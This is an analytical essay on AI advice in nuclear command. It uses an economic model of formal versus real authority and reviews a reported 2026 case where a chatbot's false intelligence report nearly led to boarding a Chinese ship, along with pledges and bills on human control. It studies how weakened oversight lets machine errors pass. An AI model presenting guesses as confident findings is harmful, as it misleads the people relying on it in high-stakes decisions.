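Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's first operational AI programme, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use. But his paper *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM. Cotton told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making", with AI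 subordinate to people. The two statements are compatible only if Cotton meant tools that work alongside the formal system.

Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, was no more specific. According to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, Correll told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was modernizing NC3 and integrating AI. He listed these as separate efforts and did not say that AI would be integrated into NC3.

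| Status | Example | Place in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Rule-based launch detection; Pathfinder's merged sensor picture | Warning |
| In use | Chatbots and targeting software for intelligence and conventional strikes | Outside, but able to influence it |
| Planned | STRATCOM's use of AI to speed up decisions | Unclear |
| Proposed by analysts | Planning cruise missile routes; offering commanders courses of action | Planning and advice |

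AI tools have spread fastest outside nuclear command. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) describes media reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran. Air Force Times cites a *Washington Post* account of software that generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day of the Iran war, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds.

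In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up military use of AI. Its aim was to put leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel", according to the Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials said that AI tools and safety standards varied across the government.

Shanahan considers these surrounding systems a less understood danger than automated launch. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed into them or could. During a nuclear crisis, a president might receive a summary of a conventional crisis without knowing that AI had written it.

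### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The distinction helps describe a leader who has the right to decide but depends on someone else's information. One of their examples is a country's president, who has real authority over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

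In their model, a principal chooses among several projects, which all look alike until someone investigates them. At least one is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The principal has probability *E* of learning what each project is worth, and an agent has probability *e*. An informed principal picks the best project, whatever the agent suggests. An uninformed principal accepts the agent's suggestion, because on average it is better than doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project is chosen.

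The agent therefore decides only when the principal is uninformed and the agent is informed:

Agent's real authority = (1 − *E*) × *e*

In a nuclear crisis, the leader is the principal, the projects are possible responses, and the agent is an adviser that may be a machine. These numbers are invented:

| | *E* | *e* | Leader decides | Adviser decides | Neither is informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
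| Long deadline, weaker machine | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Long deadline, better machine | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Short deadline, weaker machine | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Short deadline, better machine | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

With a short deadline and a better machine, the adviser's real authority rises from 0.20 to 0.81, while the leader's formal authority stays the same. The deadline reduces the leader's own share from 0.60 to 0.10. In this table, the machine's improvement doesn't reduce the leader's share, because it adds to the adviser's authority only in cases where nobody would otherwise have known what to do.

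The formula also makes an assumption that may not hold for nuclear weapons. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal follows the agent's recommendation because doing so is better on average than doing nothing. But a nuclear launch on a false alarm would be far worse than doing nothing, so an uninformed leader might sensibly refuse any recommendation to fire.

How freely a leader can reject an AI adviser's recommendation depends partly on the state's weapons. Lin notes that a state without missiles in fixed silos would be under less pressure to launch on warning. Its leader could wait for more information, so the same adviser would have less real authority.

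### How better advice weakens checking

So far the leader's chance of being informed has depended only on the deadline. In Aghion and Tirole's full model, the principal also chooses how hard to investigate, and investigates less when the agent is more likely to have the answer. The principal keeps looking until the benefit of looking further equals the cost:

(1 − *α* × *e*) × *B* = cost of a little more investigation

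*B* is the value of the principal's preferred project. *α* is the share of that value the principal can expect from the agent's preferred project, so it measures how closely their choices agree. The agent in the paper has interests of its own, such as an easier job or a better career, but a machine's choices can diverge from the leader's simply because its training data were poor.

Suppose *B* is 1, *α* is 0.8, and investigation costs *E*²/2 in total. The marginal cost of investigation is then *E*, so the leader chooses *E* = 1 − 0.8*e*. With the weaker machine (*e* = 0.5), the leader is informed 60% of the time. With the better one (*e* = 0.9), this falls to 28%, and the machine's real authority rises from 0.20 to 0.65. The leader investigates less because checking has become less worthwhile, not because of a tighter deadline, laziness or bias.

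The leader also gains from the change. The leader's expected payoff is:

*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* − *E*²/2

The payoff rises from 0.58 to 0.76, so a leader may have good reason to give up real authority. But this depends on judging the machine correctly. If the leader believes that *α* is 0.8 when it is really 0.3, replacing the weaker machine with the better one lowers the payoff from 0.48 to 0.44, because the leader checks less often and gets less from the advice than expected.

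In another version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal investigates only after the agent has made a proposal, and delay reduces the value of acting. They find that the less time the principal has, the more cursory the investigation and the more likely the principal is to rubber-stamp the proposal.

In the model, human agents make less effort to find things out when they expect their superior to overrule them. Frequent rejection doesn't have this effect on software, so leaders could check it more aggressively than they check their staff. The officers who prepare its data might still become discouraged.

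### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East circulated through the American military. It stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

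Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified communications intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

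Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN story in which two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of them and another source said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered the error and the use of AI. One source called the report "entirely false". CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying.

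The Jerusalem Post credits the analyst with finding the mistake, but CNN's own text credits officials. CNN's version means that the analyst, who was closest to the chatbot, missed the error. Everyone who read the report and helped to plan the boarding also missed it until that late check, and they seem not to have known that a chatbot was involved.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which a principal can verify without effort, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. The chatbot's finding was soft information, but the standard format made it look like the work of an analyst who had checked it, and commanders are used to relying on such documents.

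The case also exposes a weakness in applying their model to chatbots. In the model, an agent who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, but this chatbot gave an answer anyway. If an adviser does that, the last column of the table describes cases in which the leader may act on a guess, rather than cases in which nothing happens. With a short deadline, the better machine still reduces that figure from 0.45 to 0.09, which counts in its favour, but the remaining guesses look just like its sound advice.

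This case is most relevant to nuclear command through the pathway Shanahan had described a year earlier, in which generative AI used outside NC3 influences assessments that leaders later rely on. Boarding a Chinese ship could have started a crisis between two nuclear powers, whose leaders would then have been making decisions about a situation that a chatbot's mistake had helped create. The decision here was not about using nuclear weapons, however, and there is no sign that the report entered NC3.

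People stopped the operation, so human review worked in the end. Such a review is likely to happen next time only if a required check prompted this one, rather than one person's doubt. The officials also had more time than a president would have with missiles in flight.

Errors can also happen without AI. In March 2026 critics suspected that AI was to blame for an American missile strike on an Iranian school that killed more than 150 people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. According to Air Force Times, sources had told CNN that American officers based the coordinates on outdated intelligence, and a central question for the inquiries was whether anyone had verified the target. A fair assessment of AI advice would therefore compare its mistakes with those that staffs make without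 it.

### Trusting machines too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes two recent studies of it. Wharton researchers found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results and rely on a model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot tended to reinforce what its users already believed, which made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

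Both results fit the ship case, but they concern ordinary chatbot users. Officers train for years to question warnings and work in teams with procedures for doing so. They also face more stress and shorter deadlines, which Shanahan expects to make over-trust worse. The studies are a reason to worry about analysts who use chatbots, but they cannot provide a value of *E* for a president during an alarm.

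Defense One (2026) quotes a related warning that experienced analysts may lose the incentive to follow the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions. This would be a serious loss in nuclear warning, where Stanislav Petrov correctly suspected in 1983 that his computer was giving a false alarm.

Automation bias also works differently when the leader does not know that AI was used. A president who reads an intelligence summary is trusting an agency and its procedures. If an analyst accepted a chatbot's answer too readily, the president inherits that mistake, whatever their attitude to AI. Training presidents to be sceptical of computers would not help much, but a label disclosing the use of AI in the summary might.

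Shanahan writes that the opposite bias, in which people dismiss a machine's contribution in favour of their own judgement or gut instinct, could be equally calamitous in a nuclear context. A leader who ignores good advice keeps real authority but may use it badly. Petrov's story is famous because the alarm was false, but an officer who dismissed a true alarm for the same reasons could deprive a state of its chance to protect its leaders or disperse its bombers.

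### Does better information give leaders more time?

There is a serious argument that AI advice strengthens assertive control. Leaders lose real authority when they have to act before they understand what is happening. If a machine can merge sensor data, resolve contradictions and rule out false alarms faster than a staff can, the leader learns more before the deadline. In the model's terms, the machine raises *E* as well as *e*.

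In an invented example, an attack arrives in 30 minutes. Officers need 12 minutes to assess the warning, and the forces need 8 to receive the order and launch, which leaves the leader 10 minutes to decide. A machine that halves the assessment time gives the leader 16 minutes. If the extra 6 minutes let the leader question a second adviser or wait for radar data, the machine has restored some of the leader's control over the decision.

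Shanahan and Lin both accept parts of this argument. Shanahan lists better early warning among the ways AI could make nuclear relations more stable, and Lin writes that AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster. Both discuss the argument only briefly and emphasize conditions under which it fails.

Faster staff work helps the leader only if the leader gets the time it saves, and a staff that finishes sooner may instead ask for a decision sooner. Cotton's phrase "enable and accelerate decision-making" could mean faster preparation, which would help the leader, or a faster choice, which would not. Shanahan judges that the risks from greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

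An adversary's AI could also take that time away. If it could reliably locate submarines or mobile missile launchers, forces that a leader could once hold back would become vulnerable. Leaders on both sides would then feel more pressure to act early, however good their own warning systems were.

Speed is also of little use if the machine's confidence is misplaced. Lin discusses a false alarm in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape that imitated the sensor data of a real attack into a working American command computer. Lin concludes that an AI combining the sensor data would almost certainly have reported an attack, because only someone looking beyond those data could have realized what was wrong. This depends on which data the AI receives. An AI connected directly to each radar might have detected that the radars were picking up no missiles. But its designers would have had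 to anticipate that kind of fault, while a person can phone someone to check even if nobody planned for it.

In Lin's most worrying example, AI handles every step from the sensors to a confident recommendation, and a national leader then decides. This may satisfy a pledge to keep a human in the loop, but the leader can check the recommendation only against the system that produced it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, *E* is close to zero, and more time would raise it only if the leader had other information to look at.

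Shanahan adds that several AI systems may compound one another's errors. A flawed image classifier might influence a language model's summary, which might then shape the options planners offer. An adversary could start such a chain deliberately, for instance with a faked recording of a political leader. The president might see three consistent pieces of evidence that all rest on the same mistake.

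Lin proposes four criteria for judging how safe a use of AI is: whether mistakes have small consequences, whether people have time to review the output, whether they can compare it with a known truth, and whether the rest of the system still works without the AI. Choosing targets in peacetime meets more of these criteria than choosing them during an attack. Guessing an adversary's intent fits them poorly because nobody can check the answer in time.

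By the same criteria, some of the best uses of AI for central control are in screening personnel rather than advising the leader on whether to fire. The Pentagon continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as financial trouble or drug misuse. Lin suggests that AI could flag worrying information for human reviewers and help confirm a person's identity from patterns such as their walk. This would give the centre more control over who gets near the weapons, and a reviewer would have days to correct a mistake.

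### Whether leaders can and do depart from the advice

The two assessments disagree mainly about how leaders would use AI advice. If leaders can reject the advice and do so when it is wrong, the machine serves the role of a capable staff member, and central control is at least as strong as before. If they almost always accept it, real authority lies with the machine and perhaps also with the people who chose its thresholds and data.

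A leader who wants to reject a recommendation needs information that has not passed through the same machine, and enough time to use it. The leader also needs another option that is ready to carry out, which Kennedy lacked in 1961, and has to know where the advice came from. Shanahan recommends that American leaders require explicit disclosure of any generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Such a rule might have prompted questions about the Chinese ship much earlier.

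It is harder to find out whether leaders do depart from advice. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their agents, but warn that agents who expect a refusal may not make the proposal. A leader with firm control over the staff might therefore overrule them very rarely. The same problem could arise with a chatbot that adapts to its user's opinions. A president who never rejected its advice might be following it or hearing their own views repeated.

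The number of refusals is also a poor guide to their quality. Suppose a machine gives a recommendation in 100 drills, each with two possible answers, and is right in 90 of them:

| Officer | Recommendations rejected | Errors by the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 10 |
| Rejects 20 at random | 20 (2 wrong ones, 18 right ones) | 26 |
| Rejects selectively | 10 (6 wrong ones, 4 right ones) | 8 |

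The officer who rejects at random looks the most independent but makes by far the most errors. The selective officer does slightly better than the machine alone. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate why a test has to include both right and wrong advice and record how people respond to each.

Exercises could do this with reports like the one about the ship. Organizers could plant a false finding in the standard format, with a realistic deadline, and record who stops it and how many people have approved it by then. They could repeat the exercise with human analysts' errors and with true findings that look implausible. If officers and political leaders caught the machine's errors about as often as the human ones, and still accepted the true findings, that would support the view that AI advice leaves leaders in control. If false reports regularly reached the person playing the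 president, who then gave orders based on them, the president's formal authority would have made no difference to the outcome.

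## What laws and official pledges on human control rule out

A president who orders a strike because of a false report has still made the decision personally, so the order would be consistent with every promise governments have made about human control of nuclear weapons. Most of these promises are only a sentence long, so much depends on their wording. A promise might require the political leader to make the decision, or it might allow an officer to do so. It may or may not cover warning and advice, or the people who configure the machine. Outsiders may also have no way to check whether it is being kept.

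### The American, British and French formulas

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration pledged to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and ..." the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (quoted by the news site Common Dreams).

The word "informing" extends the pledge to warning, assessment and advice, where most of the automation is. But a person can be in the loop without having much influence, such as an officer who confirms a classifier's alarm in two seconds or an analyst who forwards a chatbot's finding. The government also decides for itself which actions are "critical". The false report about the Chinese ship came from outside nuclear command, so the pledge probably does not cover it.

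The pledge is worded as if the president will make the decision, but it does not guarantee that. If a president pre-delegated authority as Eisenhower did, the pledge would arguably not cover an officer's decision to fire. Because the pledge is only executive policy, a later administration could also drop it without asking Congress.

Britain and France promise "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", according to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The United States made the same promise with them in 2022. The word "sovereign" refers to the state that decides, without specifying which person does. This wording suits Britain, where a submarine commander whose letter said "use your own judgement" might have to decide with no political leader left alive.

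### The Biden–Xi statement

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This pledge covers much less than the Western commitments. It would allow AI to detect an attack, judge the enemy's intentions and recommend a response, and it would allow uncrewed machinery to carry out the order. It also allows China's reported investment in AI that helps people recognize an attack.

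Requiring human control over a decision is also looser than requiring a human to make it. If a machine started a launch and a general had half a minute to cancel it, a government might still claim that a human was in control. The US-Chinese statement does not require that human to be a political leader, and neither government offered the other a way to check compliance. The statement is not a treaty, and Biden left office two months after it was made. It still matters that China accepted the principle jointly with its main nuclear rival.

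### Section 1638

The US Congress addressed the subject in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which the AGORA database of AI laws reproduces under the title *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*. The section opens with a statement of opinion, called a "sense of Congress", that welcomes AI as a way to make early-warning networks and strategic communications more secure and planning more efficient, as long as the government takes "particular care" that AI does not put critical weapons at risk.

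Congress then states as policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", which include "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Because these human actions come when the order is carried out, the section mainly protects the steps in which officers check codes and turn keys. A system that let AI fire the missiles on the president's live order would give the president firmer control of the weapons by removing officers who could refuse, but it would violate the policy.

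The section also protects "the validation of communications from command authorities", meaning the checks that prove an order is genuine. Of the texts that governments or the United Nations have adopted on the subject, this one comes closest to dealing with configuration, but it does not mention alarm thresholds or training data.

In the nuclear AI provision of the FY2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Congress assumed that the president decides and wrote "should not" rather than "may not". The provision creates no offence, inspection or duty to report. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a press release from an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, overstates its effect by describing it as ensuring that final authorization stays under human control.

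### The bills of 2026

The next year's defence act had nearly two dozen provisions on AI. The legal think tank LawAI highlights provisions on a steering committee on advanced AI and a common way of assessing models, but none on nuclear command.

In 2023, members of Congress from both parties proposed a firmer rule, which would deny federal funds for nuclear launches by AI. According to AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, the bill stated that AI should not make "any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". It did not become law, but the Senate Armed Services Committee took up the idea in June 2026. The committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would ban autonomy and AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

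A motion to begin debating the draft in the full Senate failed on 14 July, with 50 votes for and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Liang describes the House's version as sparer and more deferential to the Pentagon. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's was still the committee text, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

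The committee largely followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The ban binds the secretary of defense and allows exceptions provided by another statute. It applies only to the decision, so AI could still give the warning, draft the options and carry out the president's order.

Coons and Reed's bill would also require testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and engineers to verify later changes to a system. Each approval would lapse after three years. However, the testing duties apply only to systems under the bill's general policy, which exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Officials could argue that early-warning software is not a weapon system and needs none of these tests. Liang adds that the Pentagon office responsible for the testing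 faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would ban AI from "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon" as well as from executing a launch. It is the only one of these bills that would prohibit a kind of advice, since an AI that drafts strike options selects targets. It would also require contractors to report within 72 hours if someone tampered with a model's training data or standing instructions. This requirement would not cover authorized changes, such as an engineer lowering an alarm threshold with permission.

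Only Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposal clearly favours assertive command. Her office's one-page summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), states that the launch decision should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". Read literally, "solely" also excludes officers, though the proposed ban concerns AI.

### The votes at the United Nations

On 6 November 2025, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on the subject by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

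In a resolution, the UN General Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. This requirement covers warning and advice as well as launch. The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines affirming that "such systems will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". These states would tell other governments how they apply the doctrines, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". Biased training data and algorithmic design appear only in the preamble, as concerns. The resolution has no legal force over national arsenals.

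In UN usage, "nuclear-weapon states" are the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, so the request for doctrines does not apply to India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. The preamble mentions pledges by all of the five except Russia, which voted against the resolution.

Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that all nuclear weapons states opposed the resolution or abstained, which means that China abstained. They find this unsurprising because these states are wary of outside regulation of their arsenals, but they still value the resolution as a platform for further talks. A vote against it did not necessarily show support for automated launch, since the United States, Britain and France had made their own pledges on human control.

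Those talks have begun slowly. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes an informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on military AI in general. The General Assembly also put the nuclear question on the provisional agenda of its 2026 session.

The table compares the texts. The last two rows are bills, not law.

| Text | Who must decide | Warning and advice | Configuring | Outside check |
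|---|---|---|---|---|
| American review, 2022 | The president, by assumption | A person in each critical action | Not covered | None |
| British and French pledge | Not specified | A person in each critical action | Not covered | None |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Any human | Not covered | Not covered | None |
| Section 1638 | The president, by assumption | AI welcome, with care | Only the validation of orders | None |
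| UN resolution, 2025 | Any human | Under human control and oversight | A worry in the preamble | Voluntary reports |
| Coons–Reed bill, 2026 | Any human | Allowed | Testing, perhaps not of warning software | Annual report to Congress |
| Gillibrand bill, 2026 | A named person or chain of people | AI may not select nuclear targets | Testing and reports of tampering | Notice to Congress |

### A human decides, but which human?

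Both of Feaver's types of command already keep a human in the decision. A human decides if only the president can order a launch and the crews have to wait for codes, and also if a Pakistani brigadier who has lost contact with headquarters fires a Nasr missile to save the battery. The Biden–Xi wording fits both cases equally well, so a promise of human control is no evidence of how centralized a state's command is.

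The same wording would have permitted Perimeter, as long as its duty officers were free to refuse. North Korea could adopt the wording without changing its law on "automatic" retaliation, if that law refers to standing orders for officers. The American formula of 2022 is stricter about Perimeter, because the system relied on sensors alone to establish that an explosion had happened, and that finding was surely critical to informing the decision.

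These texts all seem meant to prevent a system like the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed, which would choose and order a response by itself. Yet the system's defenders could reply that a human did decide, since the president approved the responses in advance. That reply works if "the decision" means adopting a rule, but then launches by a timer, a sensor network or a trained classifier could all count as being under human control. The pledges rule out automated launch only if a person has to decide after the apparent attack begins, and none of them states that condition explicitly. The UN's phrase "autonomously initiate decisions" comes closest.

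The texts also differ in the kinds of machine they cover. None distinguishes between written rules, trained classifiers and language-model agents. The Coons–Reed ban applies to "autonomy" as well as AI, so it would keep all three from making the launch decision. Section 1638 and the nuclear ban in Gillibrand's bill apply only to AI. A government could argue that neither covers a launch system built on a few written rules connected to seismic sensors, because such rules are not AI. Gillibrand's separate ban on most autonomous weapons might still cover such a system, because it applies to any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether or not it uses AI.

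### Clifford Johnson's lawsuit

In the 1980s, long before these pledges, an American citizen named Clifford Johnson sued Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger over launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warheads land. Johnson argued that so little time would remain that, whoever formally held the power to make war, it would pass in practice to computers and the officers who ran them.

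The district court dismissed Johnson's case in July 1984. *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), the transcript of his Ninth Circuit appeal hearing a year later, shows that he wanted a declaratory judgment (a ruling on what the law is) that the "capability" for launch on warning was unconstitutional. He was objecting to a system that stood ready for use, so his challenge did not have to wait for a president to use it. In 1988, Judge Beezer of the same appeals court wrote an opinion on a Californian's challenge to launch on warning. The litigation did not end the policy, and American presidents can still launch before warheads land.

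A dismissal normally comes before any trial of the facts, so the 1984 ruling would not have tested how much the computers and officers really decided. The president still had to give the order and could choose to wait, which was a good answer to Johnson's argument on formal authority, but Johnson's argument was stronger on real authority.

Under launch on warning, a human is in the loop at each critical step and the president gives the order. But pledges on human control do not guarantee that the president has enough time or independent information to conclude that the machine's warning is wrong.

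### Whether the pledges are useful

The case for the pledges is that they rule out the most dangerous arrangement, a machine that can start a nuclear war with nobody able to refuse, while giving up almost nothing of military value. They also give officials a reason to reject proposals for such a system. The pledges may make automated nuclear threats harder to use as well, because a leader who had promised human control would have to break that promise in public to announce a dead hand, and a secret one would not frighten anybody. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find broad agreement among states that humans should stay in control of nuclear decisions.

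Critics can reply that such agreement is easy because it requires states to give up so little. If Shanahan is right about what nuclear states intend, the pledges may forbid something that nobody was planning. Su and colleagues also find that states have not defined "human control" or settled which actions it covers. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an assessment by the Indian think tank ORF, calls the UN resolution a cautious step, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

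AI is spreading through the work that comes before a decision. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a 2026 speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of STRATCOM, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help to analyse vast streams of data. This goes beyond the command's earlier talk of plans, but it still does not place AI in the launch process. Kimball warned that faster operations could weaken human oversight of both nuclear plans and the decisions based on them. Kennedy had full control of the decision in 1961 but almost none over the plan, which supports this worry.

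The pledges seem worth having for the narrow case they cover, but they offer little protection against a bad threshold, a misleading summary or options that a machine has already narrowed. There is no public evidence that any state has changed its nuclear command because of them, though such evidence would be hard to obtain.

### Making human control checkable

Su and colleagues recommend that nuclear-armed states first identify which features of AI they find destabilizing in each other's systems. The states could then work out what human oversight requires for each nuclear function, and support it with safety standards and reliability tests. The researchers favour small goals that states can reach soon through existing forums, such as the summits on responsible military AI.

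The American bills have more concrete mechanisms. Under Gillibrand's, every high-consequence use of AI would need an identified person, or chain of people, with the "authority and practical ability to pause, override, deactivate, or terminate" it. Those people would also need enough information to understand the basis of the AI's important outputs, as far as technically possible. A senior official would have to approve each use in writing, and Congress would normally get 15 days' notice of a new category of use. These requirements would come much closer to protecting real authority than a promise of a human in the loop. But it is unclear how much of nuclear command the bill would cover. Its definition of high-consequence uses mentions anything related to nuclear command, control and communications, while the list of uses that the secretary must designate names only nuclear targeting and launch.

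The Senate committee's draft would create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to Liang. The register could show whether people catch a machine's errors, which no pledge can establish. It would be most useful if it also covered tools outside nuclear command, such as the chatbot behind the report about the Chinese ship.

These measures would let one branch of a government check another, but checking a rival's system is much harder. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a state could change its software an hour after an inspection. The state would also be reluctant to reveal its alarm thresholds, because an enemy who knew them could stay below them or set off false alarms on purpose.

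A state could still make a more exact promise without revealing any settings, for example that no launch order will leave its command centre until the head of government or a lawful successor has made the decision after the warning and has spoken to an officer who has seen the original sensor readings. Its own legislators could check this by watching exercises and reading the records. A rival would have to take most of it on trust, but would at least know what the promise meant. A state that intends to let officers fire when its leaders are dead could not honestly make this promise.
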